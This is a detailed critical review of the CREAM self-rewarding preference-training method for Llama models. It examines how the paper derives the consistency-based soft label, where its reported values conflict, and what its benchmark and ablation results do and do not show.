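Lemma 3.4 connects tau with λ, the weight on the penalty for confident preferences. Let d be the probability that the two models disagree about the order of two newly sampled answers. They agree with probability 1 − d, so the average tau is (1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d.

Wang and colleagues write this average as 1 − 4q, where q is the probability that the current model prefers the first answer and the previous model prefers the second. The two forms are equal because the answers are independent samples from one model, so swapping their order does not change their joint distribution. The opposite disagreement therefore also has probability q, and d = 2q.

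They then set the penalty weight λ equal to the disagreement rate d. The lemma proves how tau relates to the disagreement rate, but it does not show why a disagreement rate of 0.2 should give a penalty weight of 0.2 rather than, say, 0.1 or 1.

Wang and colleagues also define λ inconsistently. Equation 3.8 defines it by how often the two models agree, which would put the heaviest penalty on rankings that match perfectly, the opposite of what they intend. The lemma, its proof and the algorithm all use disagreement, so equation 3.8 is probably a slip.

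The last step turns λ into C. The algorithm's approximation, 1 − λ, is just the agreement rate, and it falls further and further below the exact value from Theorem 3.3, (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ), as disagreement grows:

| Disagreement rate λ | C in the algorithm | Its target margin | Exact C | Its target margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.92 | 2.44 | 0.93 | 2.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.86 | 1.79 |
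| 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 1.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.61 | 0.39 | −0.45 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The exact C never falls below 2/3, even if the two models disagree on every pair. The algorithm can produce values below 1/2 only because it applies the approximation far outside the range where it is accurate.

The approximation may still be the more sensible rule over part of this range. At a disagreement rate of 0.5, the rankings agree no more often than two random ones would. If agreement is the only evidence about the label, a C of 0.5, which favours neither answer, is then more appropriate than the exact value of 0.75. This argument no longer applies below 0.5.

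### Agreement below one half

Wang and colleagues report an average C of 0.39 at the start of CREAM training. The reversed pair then has a weight of 0.61 and the original pair 0.39. The loss is smallest at a margin of −0.45, a mild preference for the answer the current model ranked last. When a pair's margin is 0, this soft label pushes it down with a strength of 0.11, while a hard label would push it up with a strength of 0.5.

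In their appendix, they address the concern that CREAM might train on reversed preferences. They argue that C will rarely come near 0, because the previous model would have to rank all five answers in exactly the opposite order, and consecutive models tend to behave alike since each trains on preferences from the one before. They call 0.39 acceptable and say it won't make training rely heavily on reversed preferences.

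But the reversal begins once C falls below ½, so a C of 0.39, though far from 0, still trains the model towards the wrong end of its own ranking. The argument about consecutive models also doesn't cover the first preference round, because M1 was fine-tuned on human-written answers, not on preferences supplied by M0.

The reply also doesn't explain why agreement would be lower than chance. Two unrelated rankings agree on half of all pairs on average. With five answers per prompt and about 9,600 prompts in the round, random variation would move the average C by only about 0.002, so a value of 0.39 needs a systematic cause. If 0.39 is the agreement between M1 and M0, the mixed scores in the first round are a plausible cause.

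Even a genuine disagreement between the models would not justify the reversal, because when one answer is better, the disagreement does not show which model is right. Using a C below ½ in effect favours the older model's choice. In the first round, that model has not yet had the fine-tuning, and its choice is based on a likelihood score that favours short answers. Because C is an average, the reversal also applies to pairs on which both models agree.

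Ordinary label smoothing excludes this case. OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, permits smoothing values from 0 to 0.5, according to its documentation, *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)*, but a C of 0.39 corresponds to smoothing of 0.61. Someone implementing CREAM could stay within the range by raising any C below ½ to ½, or by using the exact formula. Wang and colleagues mention neither safeguard in the instructions for their code.

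### Which value entered which round

The order of the commands in those instructions shows which models are compared for each round. Agreement between M1 and M0 sets the C that Wang and colleagues use to train M1 into M2, and agreement between M2 and M1 sets the C for training M2 into M3.

The reported values are harder to match to the rounds. In a breakdown of CREAM's training examples, Wang and colleagues give an average C of 0.39 for "M1 - M2" and 0.92 for "M2 - M3". Elsewhere they report that CREAM's agreement rate is 0.73 between M1 and M2 and 0.92 between M2 and M3, and they give 0.39 as the rate between M1 and M2 under plain self-rewarding.

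The two sets of figures conflict as printed, though different prompts might explain the gap. If the labels in the breakdown name the two models compared, the first value should be 0.73. If they name a training step, the second should be 0.73, because the step from M2 to M3 uses the agreement between M2 and M1. M3 may therefore have trained with a target margin of either 0.99 or 2.44, and it is uncertain whether M2 trained with a reversed label.

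Another of their experiments gives a reason to doubt that it did. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the DPO loss in plain self-rewarding by −0.25, M2 could no longer write fluent sentences. For a pair with a margin of 0, a C of 0.39 has nearly the same effect as multiplying the loss by −0.22, yet CREAM's M2 stayed fluent. This may be because C was higher than 0.39 in that round, or because a soft label stops lowering the margin once it reaches −0.45, while a negative weight pushes the margin down harder as it falls.

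The amount of fine-tuning also affects the first C, since it determines how far M1 has moved from M0. Wang and colleagues report three epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ in the paper, but their example command runs for five epochs at 5 × 10⁻⁶, so a user who follows it may get a different C.

### The reference model during training

A margin has meaning only relative to a reference model. Wang and colleagues use M0 as the reference for scoring, but in line 14 of the algorithm they write the DPO loss with the current model as its argument and no separate symbol for the reference. The current model could therefore be only the starting point of training, or also the reference. Their training command doesn't settle this, because it loads the current model without specifying a reference.

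The choice of reference model changes what a given C does. In the example above, M2's implicit rewards for V and Z are 9 and 1, so with β = 0.1 the pair starts with a margin of 0.8 relative to M0. If M0 is the training reference, training with C = 0.8 raises this margin to 1.39 and lowers any margin that starts above 1.39. If M2 is the reference, every margin starts at 0 and training raises them all. Reaching 1.39 relative to M2 would bring this pair to 2.19 relative to M0.

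The choice of reference matters even more when C is 0.39. With M0 as the reference, the target moves the pair from 0.8 to −0.45, reversing the model's preference. With M2 as the reference, the pair moves from 0 to −0.45, which is still 0.35 in favour of V relative to M0. The derivation uses the same reference for labelling and learning, which points to M0. In that case, C limits the total confidence built up since M0. Under the M2 reading, C limits only what each round adds, so the total can keep growing.

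### One value for every pair

Wang and colleagues justify comparing rounds with an argument about individual pairs. If two answers are equally good, they expect random noise in training to make the model's preference between them oscillate around 0.5 from round to round. If one answer is better, the preference should settle near 0 or 1. The tied pair would then show low agreement, and the model would learn less from it. (A preference that training reinforces in every round, such as one for a familiar opening phrase, would not oscillate in this way.)

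The algorithm departs from this argument because line 11 averages agreement over all prompts before training starts. Suppose the two models agree completely on half the prompts and only at chance level on the other half. C is then 0.75, and every pair in the round has a target margin of 1.10. A tied pair should have a target of 0, so training still makes the model overconfident about it. A clear pair, which both models ranked the same way, gets the same target as a tied one. The method adjusts confidence in the labels for a whole round, but it cannot identify which labels are ambiguous.

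The average also covers many pairs that the model never trains on. In the example with V to Z, both disagreements are between neighbours in the ranking. The two models agree on the pair that enters the loss, V against Z, but its label is softened to 0.8 because of the disagreements on other pairs. With five answers, the previous model can only reverse the top and bottom answers if it also disagrees about at least three other pairs, because placing Z above V means placing each of the three middle answers either above V or below Z. So if a prompt's agreement rate is above 0.6, both models agree on its training pair. Because the answers in the training pair are the furthest apart in the current ranking, the agreement rate over all pairs will tend to understate how consistently the models order them.

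Averaging across prompts has a statistical advantage. With ten pairs per prompt, the agreement rate for a single prompt can take only eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and it is very noisy. Two unrelated rankings of five answers would agree on at least eight of the ten pairs about 12% of the time. A method that set C separately for each prompt would give the labels for such prompts a strength of 0.8 or more without evidence. It would also apply fully reversed hard labels whenever the two rankings happened to be exact opposites.

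Wang and colleagues defend the average as a lower-variance estimate of uncertainty, which they treat as a property of the model and not of each example. Their code offers both the average and per-example rates, and the average did better in their tests.

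## Training experiments against plain self-rewarding

Wang and colleagues trained several Llama models with CREAM and compared them with models trained on their own hard labels. After two preference rounds, CREAM's average accuracy was higher on every model, by 2.7 to 10.4 percentage points. Most of that lead comes from a collapse in plain self-rewarding's accuracy on some models and from CREAM's gain over M1 on others.

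### Models, prompts and baselines

The main experiments start from the chat versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion). To obtain M1, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 3,400 human-written examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. This barely changed average accuracy, which rose from 79.85% to 80.24% for Llama 3 and from 49.25% to 49.35% for Llama 2, so a gain over M1 is also a gain over Meta's chat model.

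The preference rounds used 21,000 prompts without answers. Some came from the Open Assistant examples and the rest from the training questions of five benchmarks. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests of school science, OpenBookQA covers elementary science facts, SIQA covers everyday social situations, and GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems. Each trained model then answered the benchmarks' test questions by taking the most probable token at each step, and an answer counted only if it matched the correct one exactly.

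The plain baseline ranks answers by implicit reward, as CREAM does, and differs only in using hard labels, so the comparison isolates the effect of the labels. Yuan and colleagues, however, ranked answers with a judging prompt. Wang and colleagues also tested a judging-prompt version on Llama 3. It reached 77.62% at M2 and 77.17% at M3, both below M1, while the implicit-reward version reached 80.71% at M3. CREAM was therefore compared with the stronger of the two baselines. The judging prompt's poor result doesn't contradict the gains that Yuan and colleagues reported, because their model had 70 billion parameters and had been trained to grade on human examples.

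A third method, Oracle, ranks answers with InternLM2, a separately trained reward model, and uses the benchmarks' answer keys to make the resulting labels more accurate. Wang and colleagues included it to show how well plain self-rewarding could do if its labels were nearly always right.

### Accuracy after two preference rounds

The table gives the average accuracy over the five benchmarks, in per cent.

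| Initial model | Method | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Plain | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3 | CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| Llama 3 | Oracle | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 |
| Llama 2, 7B | Plain | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Llama 2, 7B | CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| Llama 2, 7B | Oracle | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 |
| Llama 2, 13B | Plain | 55.41 | 54.88 | 49.33 |
| Llama 2, 13B | CREAM | 55.41 | 56.11 | 57.46 |
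| Llama 3 base | Plain | 34.52 | 33.62 | 35.55 |
| Llama 3 base | CREAM | 34.52 | 35.52 | 42.67 |

On Llama 3, CREAM's M3 beat M1 on all five benchmarks, by 2.6 to 3.8 points. Plain self-rewarding ended about half a point above M1 on average. The two methods differed most on GSM8K, where CREAM reached 81.73% and plain self-rewarding reached 77.48%, slightly below M1.

The results were different for the smaller Llama 2 model. Plain self-rewarding lost about 14 points on each of the three science benchmarks and 2 to 3 points on SIQA and GSM8K. CREAM also lost points on four of the five benchmarks in its first round, but it recovered to finish 1.16 points above M1. Oracle finished 10 points above M1, so better labels could have improved this model far more than CREAM did. CREAM's smaller gain is what one would expect, because a soft label limits the damage from a wrong verdict without correcting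 it.

On Llama 3, CREAM scored 1.25 points higher than Oracle, which Wang and colleagues present as a notable success. Most of this lead comes from one benchmark. Oracle's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 80.82% at M2 to 76.04% at M3, and without that fall the two methods would have finished about 0.3 points apart. Oracle had already reached 83.09% after a single round.

Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the fall on GSM8K, because the labels drew on the answer keys. Repeated training on hard labels may hurt performance even when the labels are correct, for example by pushing margins too far. If so, CREAM's advantage on GSM8K would come partly from gentler training rather than from lower confidence in particular labels. But the fall was seen in only one run, so it could be due to chance.

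### Five preference rounds on Llama 3

Wang and colleagues then continued both Llama 3 runs for three more rounds:

| Method | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

In successive rounds after M2, plain self-rewarding lost 0.3, 1.4, 3.8 and 7.0 points. Losses would grow like this if each model's mistakes made the next model's labels worse, but the pattern doesn't prove that the labels were responsible, since every round also moves the model further from its starting point. The steepest fall was again in mathematics, where accuracy dropped from 75.83% at M4 to 64.22% at M5.

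CREAM peaked at M4 and then lost 0.9 points over two rounds. Wang and colleagues describe this as convergence. Between M4 and M6, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.8 points on four benchmarks and rose slightly on GSM8K. This could be a plateau or the start of a slow decline, and five rounds are too few to tell which.

The five CREAM rounds used about 9,590 prompts each, or nearly 48,000 in total, but the pool held only 21,000, so Wang and colleagues must have reused prompts or added new ones. If they reused the same prompts for both methods, the comparison remains fair, but the plain model may have collapsed faster because it kept training on its own judgments of the same prompts.

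### Preventing collapse and improving on M1

CREAM's lead over plain self-rewarding combines two effects. One is that CREAM avoids a loss, and the other is that it improves on the model it started from. Measuring each method's change from M1, in points, separates them:

| Model and round | Plain | CREAM | CREAM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, M3 | +0.47 | +3.13 | 2.66 |
| Llama 3, M6 | −11.65 | +2.49 | 14.14 |
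| Llama 2 7B, M3 | −9.27 | +1.16 | 10.43 |
| Llama 2 13B, M3 | −6.08 | +2.05 | 8.13 |
| Llama 3 base, M3 | +1.03 | +8.15 | 7.12 |

The evidence that CREAM prevents collapse is strong. Plain self-rewarding lost 6 to 12 points on both sizes of Llama 2 and in the long Llama 3 run, and CREAM finished above M1 each time. The 13B experiment is especially useful because Wang and colleagues did not adjust any settings for the larger model. In that experiment, plain self-rewarding cut GSM8K accuracy from 36.09% to 20.77%, while CREAM ended at 36.62%. However, a simple penalty related to KL regularisation also prevented collapse, keeping the smaller Llama 2 model at 48.08%.

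Early stopping can also prevent the decline. A developer with a few hundred labelled validation questions would notice it and keep the best checkpoint, which for plain self-rewarding is M2 on Llama 3 and M1 on both sizes of Llama 2. The best CREAM models lead those checkpoints by 2.66, 1.16 and 2.05 points. A method that doesn't need to be stopped at the right moment is still useful without labelled questions, which are often unavailable in self-rewarding.

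The gains over M1 are smaller, so chance matters more. Wang and colleagues give standard deviations for their agreement rates but no error bars for the accuracies, and no repeated runs with different random seeds. One can estimate part of the uncertainty from the test set sizes, which usually range from 500 questions for OpenBookQA to 2,376 for ARC-Easy. If a model has accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Combining the five benchmarks gives a standard error of about 0.9 points for the difference between two Llama 2 models and about 0.7 points for two Llama 3 models.

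By this estimate, CREAM's gain over M1 is 4.5 standard errors on Llama 3, 2.3 on Llama 2 13B and only 1.3 on Llama 2 7B, which could easily be chance. The estimate somewhat overstates the uncertainty by treating the two models' mistakes as independent, although both answered the same questions. It also understates the uncertainty by leaving out variation between training runs, since a second run with identical settings would sample different answers and produce a different model. The size of that variation is unknown. It would need to be very large to explain the collapses, which recurred on three models, but it could account for much of a 1- or 2-point gain.

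The 13B gain also comes largely from OpenBookQA, the smallest test set, where accuracy rose by 5.8 points, more than the other four benchmarks' gains combined.

Another experiment on Llama 3 follows the same pattern. When Wang and colleagues applied CREAM's soft labels to rankings from a judging prompt, M3 reached 80.59%, compared with 77.17% with hard labels. The soft labels prevented the decline, but M3 scored only 0.35 points higher than M1.

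### The base-model result

The largest gain over M1 came from the base version of Llama 3, which has had no training to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues included it to test whether the method needs a model that is already well aligned. Implicit rewards measure how training has changed a model's probabilities, so they are meaningful only if that training taught the model something about good answers. CREAM gained 1 point in the first round and 7.15 in the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that M2 was better aligned than M1, so it produced better rankings.

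Part of the gain may simply come from the model learning to answer in a form that the exact-match test accepts. SIQA questions have three options, so random guessing would give about 33%. The base model scored 23.95%, M1 scored 26.51% and CREAM's M3 scored 33.62%. A model that scores below chance is probably failing to give its answer in an accepted form. The first stage of training, fine-tuning on 3,400 general conversations, also raised GSM8K accuracy from 4.02% to 51.25%, and those conversations can hardly have taught the model so much arithmetic.

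Much of CREAM's 8-point gain may therefore come from more reliable formatting. OpenBookQA accuracy, for instance, rose from 33.40% to 49.00%, while the chat version of the same model scores about 86%. Stating answers clearly is a real improvement, and CREAM achieved it while plain self-rewarding mostly did not. But this improvement provides little evidence on whether soft labels help a model that already follows instructions.

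### Comparisons judged by GPT-4o

Exact-match accuracy depends only on the final answer, so Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare whole responses in pairs:

| CREAM model | Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | M1 | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| M3 | CREAM M2 | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| M2 | Plain M2 | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| M3 | Plain M3 | 34% | 45% | 21% |
| M2 | Oracle M2 | 10% | 53% | 37% |
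| M3 | Oracle M3 | 11% | 64% | 25% |

In GPT-4o's comparisons, CREAM beat plain self-rewarding in both rounds, and each CREAM model beat its predecessor. Excluding ties, CREAM won 59% of its comparisons with the plain method at M2 and 62% at M3.

CREAM lost to Oracle more than twice as often as it won, even at M3. Wang and colleagues emphasise that CREAM's wins and ties increased between rounds, but most of the increase was in ties. They don't name the base model beside these results. If it was Llama 2, GPT-4o's judgements are consistent with the accuracy scores, on which Oracle led by almost 9 points. If it was Llama 3, they conflict with the accuracy scores, on which CREAM led.

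They also leave out the number of comparisons, which determines how strong the evidence is. With 100 prompts, 34 wins to 21 losses would be weak evidence that one model is better, since two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. With 1,000 prompts, the same percentages would be strong evidence.

### Benchmarks and alignment

Wang and colleagues describe their results as gains in "alignment performance", but most of the evidence is accuracy on science, social reasoning and mathematics questions. Accuracy is useful for studying a self-labelling loop because each question has a known answer, and a model cannot raise its score by writing longer or more flattering responses. A 14-point fall in accuracy is unambiguous, while a fall in a judge's preference might reflect a change of style. But accuracy on these benchmarks does not measure whether a model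 is honest, refuses harmful requests or helps with open-ended tasks, which is what most people mean by alignment.

It is also an indirect test of CREAM's main idea. The argument for softening labels concerns pairs of answers that are about equally good. On a benchmark with one correct answer, most such pairs consist of two right answers or two wrong ones. These pairs are common. If a model gets 80% of its sampled answers right, all five answers will be right on about a third of prompts (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), or more if some prompts are easier than others. The label on such a pair can reward clear reasoning or a familiar opening phrase, and the exact-match score will reflect the difference only if it later affects the final answers. The experiments show that softening protects accuracy, but not whether it does so by reducing confidence on near-ties.

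Most of the training prompts came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, so the two are closely similar. CREAM had no access to the correct answers, so this isn't leakage of the test set in the usual sense, but the model was trained on the same question formats and subjects for two to five rounds. Plain self-rewarding had the same exposure, so the comparison between the methods is fair. It is less certain whether the gain over M1 would carry over to other tasks, because the accuracy tests include no benchmark from outside the training mixture. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, tested their models on general instructions from AlpacaEval.

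### Older models and independent checks

Wang and colleagues say they used small models because their computing resources were limited, and argue that small models matter to users who can't send medical or private data to a commercial service. The largest model they tested has 13 billion parameters, and Llama 2 and Llama 3 date from 2023 and 2024. How much plain self-rewarding harms a model seems to depend on the model. Over two rounds, it lost 9.3 points on Llama 2 7B and 6.1 on Llama 2 13B, while the Llama 3 chat model held steady and began to fall quickly only after M4. The 70-billion-parameter model that Yuan and colleagues trained was still improving at M3, though with a different labelling method and a different test. A stronger current model might therefore collapse later, or not at all within a practical number of rounds. CREAM would then have less decline to prevent, and its value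 would depend on the smaller gains over M1.

All these results come from the group that designed the method. Wang and colleagues presented CREAM as a poster at ICLR 2025, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, but peer reviewers rarely rerun training experiments. Zhou and colleagues, Fu and colleagues and *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) all cite CREAM, but citing a paper does not confirm its results.

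Wang and colleagues have released their code, training prompts and test sets, so others could check the results independently. The most informative check would repeat the plain and CREAM runs with several random seeds on a recent model, and add a test on tasks that the training prompts don't cover. Whoever runs it would also need to state which fine-tuning settings produced M1, since the paper and the published command give different ones.

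## Which part of the method produces the gain

On Llama 3, CREAM's M3 averaged 83.37%, compared with 80.71% for plain self-rewarding's M3. CREAM restrains the preference update and uses a second judge to set the strength of the restraint. Any restraint, or any second judge, might have worked as well. Wang and colleagues trained variants that help separate these possibilities. The averages below are for Llama 3 at M3 unless stated otherwise.

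Each variant had one training run. The standard error is about 0.7 points, not counting variation between training runs, so a gap much below 1.5 points is weak evidence on its own. Most of the gaps at M2 are too small to interpret, since every variant that ranked by implicit reward and gave DPO a positive weight scored between 80.62% and 81.73%. Clear differences between the variants appear only in the second round.

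### Other ways to restrain the update

One rival adds a penalty to the plain DPO loss:

λ [π(y)/π_ref(y) − π(y′)/π_ref(y′)]²,

where y is the chosen answer and y′ the rejected one. Wang and colleagues allowed λ to range from 0.1 to 1.0. This variant reached 81.81%, and they conclude that CREAM works better than directly restricting the KL divergence from the reference model.

But the penalty is not a KL divergence, and it acts on probability ratios instead of their logarithms, so it penalises the same reward margin more heavily when the rewards are higher. If the two answers have implicit rewards of 3 and 1, the ratios are 20.1 and 2.7 and the squared difference is about 302. With rewards of −1 and −3, the margin is the same but the squared difference is only 0.1. The penalty therefore hardly restrains a model that widens the margin by making both answers less probable, as DPO often does.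 A better test of KL restraint would raise β, the strength of DPO's own penalty for drift, but Wang and colleagues report results only for β = 0.1.

CREAM's gain might also come simply from taking smaller steps. To test this, Wang and colleagues multiplied the plain DPO loss by a constant. A weight of 0.25 gave 81.32% and a weight of 0.5 gave 81.10%, even though both runs started from the best M2 found across the weights. They argue that scaling the loss acts like lowering the learning rate, so the soft label must have a different effect.

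The scaling probably didn't make the steps smaller. Training used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. Multiplying the loss by 0.25 shrinks both quantities equally, so the step hardly changes, apart from side effects such as gradient clipping. The results with negative weights fit this account, since a weight of −0.25 destroyed M2's fluency just as −1 did. The effect of a soft label doesn't cancel out in the same way, because its gradient reverses direction at the target margin.

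If this is right, the runs with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 are nearly three repeats of plain self-rewarding. Their M2 averages were 81.29%, 80.62% and 80.99%. These show no trend, and their spread roughly indicates how much a score can vary by chance. Whether a lower learning rate would match CREAM remains untested.

The closest alternative is conservative DPO, an earlier label-smoothing method that uses the same loss as CREAM but with C set by hand instead of computed. Wang and colleagues searched over C values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and got 81.29%. Only 0.7 and 0.9 were plausible choices, because the lower values don't favour the chosen answer.

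On Llama 2, CREAM finished 10.43 points above plain self-rewarding, and the hand-set rate recovered 9.87 of those points, ending at 49.95%. According to *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), conservative DPO has a steadying effect because it aims for a fixed distance from the reference model. That would explain why a fixed rate was enough to stop the collapse on Llama 2. On Llama 3, where plain self-rewarding had not yet collapsed, the hand-set rate recovered only 0.58 of CREAM's 2.66-point lead.

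The Llama 3 result is hard to explain, because within a round CREAM is just conservative DPO with a computed label value. It is unclear from the reported figures whether C was 0.73 or 0.92 in the second round, but the search included a value close to each. The target margin is 2.20 for a label of 0.9 and 2.44 for a label of 0.92, and that difference can hardly produce a gap of 2 points.

The gap may instead come from how C changes between rounds. If the first-round value was 0.39, CREAM barely pushed the model in that round and pushed it much harder in the next. A single hand-set value for both rounds could not do this. Wang and colleagues don't report which value performed best in the search, or whether they searched each round separately. Setting the computed values by hand would be the same as running CREAM, so comparing the rankings contributes a rule for choosing one number per round.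 This rule also avoids the computation needed for a search, as the paper points out.

### More judges, and a different score

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a committee of judges would do as well. In each round they trained three copies of the model with different learning rates and had all three score the answers. Ranking by the average score gave 81.34%, and ranking by the lowest of the three gave 80.98%. Neither result is distinguishable from that of plain self-rewarding.

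The committee's labels were still hard, so this experiment tests whether three judges rank better than one. It leaves untested the idea that motivated CREAM, which is that disagreement could be used to soften the labels. The copies also differed only in learning rate, so they probably shared many of their mistakes. A higher learning rate tends to move a copy's probabilities further from M0's, which would give that copy larger implicit rewards and more influence on the average.

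Committees can help when their members have different biases. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) trained a model to summarise text on preference data that they had skewed towards longer or shorter summaries. They built five reward models from subsets with different skews. At each step, the policy learned from whichever reward model it already matched best, with a penalty that kept it close to its starting point. When the data favoured shorter summaries, this method generally beat every method with a single reward model, including DPO and IPO.

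Fisch and colleagues also tried a committee of successive checkpoints of one reward model and saw no gain. CREAM's two judges are successive checkpoints too. The parallel is imperfect because the committee supplied reward targets rather than setting a soft label, but the result suggests that checkpoints of one model may be too alike to serve as independent judges.

A simpler method from the same paper, Distilled DPO, softens each pair separately. It replaces the label with the difference between two explicit rewards and trains the margin to match it:

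(r(y) − r(y′) − m)².

Distilled DPO sets a target margin near zero when two answers have nearly equal rewards, and a large one when one answer is clearly better. A self-rewarding model can't use its own implicit rewards for this, because the current model already fits them perfectly and would learn nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore took the rewards from a judging prompt. Distilled DPO scored 80.43% at M2 and 79.49% at M3.

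The fair comparison for Distilled DPO is CREAM with the same prompt, which scored 80.18% after one round and 80.59% after two. Distilled DPO was slightly ahead after the first round and 1.1 points behind after the second, but neither gap is large enough to interpret. Both methods finished more than 2 points above training on hard labels from the same prompt. The 3.9-point gap between Distilled DPO and the main version of CREAM is therefore largely due to the prompt.

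Wang and colleagues did not try the five-model version, saying that training and storing so many models takes too many resources. They also object to the penalty that Fisch and colleagues add to keep the policy near its reference, arguing that a self-rewarding model should move further from the reference as it improves.

Crossing the two ways of scoring answers with the two kinds of label shows how much each choice matters:

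| Ranking score | Hard labels | CREAM's soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging prompt | 77.17 | 80.59 |
| Implicit reward | 80.71 | 83.37 |

Softening the labels adds 3.42 points when a judging prompt supplies the scores and 2.66 when the implicit reward does. Switching from the prompt to the implicit reward adds 3.54 points with hard labels and 2.78 with soft ones. The choice of score therefore matters about as much as the softening, and each helps without the other. The main version of CREAM compares two different quantities in the first round, but the results with the prompt make this less of a concern. With the prompt, M0 and M1 give the same kind of score, and softening already adds 2.56 points at M2.

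### One rate for the round or one for each pair

On their conference poster, Wang and colleagues describe CREAM as "preventing the model from learning from preference pairs with low consistency". The main algorithm doesn't do this, since it gives every pair in a round the same C. They also tested a version that does, in which each pair gets the agreement rate of its own prompt. That version reached 82.24%, which is 1.13 points below the version that uses a single average.

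Another experiment mixed hard and soft labels. Pairs whose own consistency rate exceeded a threshold kept a hard label, and the rest got CREAM's usual soft label. A threshold of 0 gives plain self-rewarding, and a threshold of 1 gives CREAM.

| Pairs that kept a hard label | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|
| All (plain self-rewarding) | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Rate above 0.1 | 81.29 | 81.34 |
| Rate above 0.3 | 81.34 | 81.78 |
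| Rate above 0.5 | 81.48 | 82.27 |
| Rate above 0.7 | 81.40 | 82.32 |
| Rate above 0.9 | 81.73 | 83.38 |
| None (CREAM) | 81.72 | 83.37 |

The scores in the M3 column rise at almost every step as more pairs receive soft labels. Most of the steps are too small to interpret individually, but the overall pattern is better evidence than any single gap. The scores are highest when few or no pairs keep a hard label. If CREAM worked by picking out doubtful pairs, the best score should instead come from a middle threshold, which softens doubtful pairs and leaves clear ones at full strength.

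The 0.9 row is the one possible exception. Because agreement rates are multiples of 0.1, a rate above 0.9 means that both models ranked all five answers identically. If agreement in the second round averaged 0.92, perhaps a third of the pairs met this condition. Giving those pairs hard labels did not reduce performance. Their labels may have been unusually reliable, or hard labels on any third of the pairs may do no harm. Giving hard labels to a random third would distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues report no such control.

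This row is also the closest to a repeat of CREAM. In the breakdown for the first round, only 5% of the pairs had rates in the top fifth of the scale, so the two runs were almost the same up to M2, and they finished within 0.01 points of each other. Such close scores make it less likely that CREAM's 83.37%, which every comparison in this section relies on, came from a lucky run.

Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker result of the per-pair rates to variance, and their measurements confirm that these rates are noisy. The agreement rate between two unrelated rankings of five answers has a standard deviation of 0.20. Between M1 and M2 of plain self-rewarding, the measured standard deviation across prompts was 0.21, so nearly all the variation between prompts could have been chance.

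Another explanation is that overall label smoothing produces most of the gain, and that agreement on a single prompt is weak evidence about its pair. The per-pair rates are noisy under both explanations, but better estimates would help distinguish them. Ranking ten answers per prompt instead of five would cut the chance variation from 0.20 to 0.12. Per-pair rates should then perform better than the average if there is a useful signal beneath the noise, but at best equally well if the gain comes from smoothing.

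The smoothing explanation needs fewer assumptions, because the version that scored 83.37% uses no information about individual pairs. Its main difficulty is that smoothing with a hand-set rate also smooths every label, but reached only 81.29%. If the explanation is right, either the level of smoothing in each round matters a great deal or the hand-set run scored low by chance.

Other researchers still treat pairs separately when the labels come from a fixed dataset. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) replaces the fixed smoothing rate with a per-pair confidence derived from reward scores. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, penalise overconfidence where the preference signal is weak, and report better robustness to noisy preferences than existing DPO variants. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates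 whether each label is correct, reversed or a tie. The failure of CREAM's per-pair version is therefore not evidence against per-pair softening in general. That version may have failed because it used two rankings of five answers as the signal.

### The second judge and the measure of agreement

The previous round's model is a convenient second judge, but an external one should be better informed. Wang and colleagues tested this in the first preference round by replacing M0 with Oracle's external reward model. Averaging their benchmark scores gives these results at M2:

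| Model | M0 as second judge | External second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 81.72 | 81.58 |
| Llama 2 | 48.83 | 50.16 |

The Llama 3 scores are effectively equal. On Llama 2, the external judge was 1.33 points better, about one and a half standard errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 is better aligned to begin with and so can serve as its own check. This explanation is plausible, but the Llama 2 gap is too small to establish it.

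The external model makes a much larger difference when it chooses the labels than when it only sets C. On Llama 2, using it to choose the labels raised M2 to 58.86%, a gain of 9.51 points over M1, compared with 0.81 points when it served as the second judge. As the second judge, its judgements of thousands of answers affect training only through C, a single number. Wang and colleagues don't report the value of C that each judge produced, although C should be the only difference between the two runs.

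They also compared Kendall's tau with two other measures of agreement. Spearman's coefficient uses the squared difference between each answer's two ranks, so it penalises large moves more heavily. TopOrder checks only whether both models pick the same best answer and the same worst one. For the rankings 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, Kendall's tau gives a C of 0.8 and Spearman's coefficient, rescaled in the same way, gives 0.9. TopOrder gives 0 because the models disagree on both the best and the worst answer.

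| Measure | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| Spearman | 80.63 | 82.14 |
| TopOrder | 80.97 | 81.41 |

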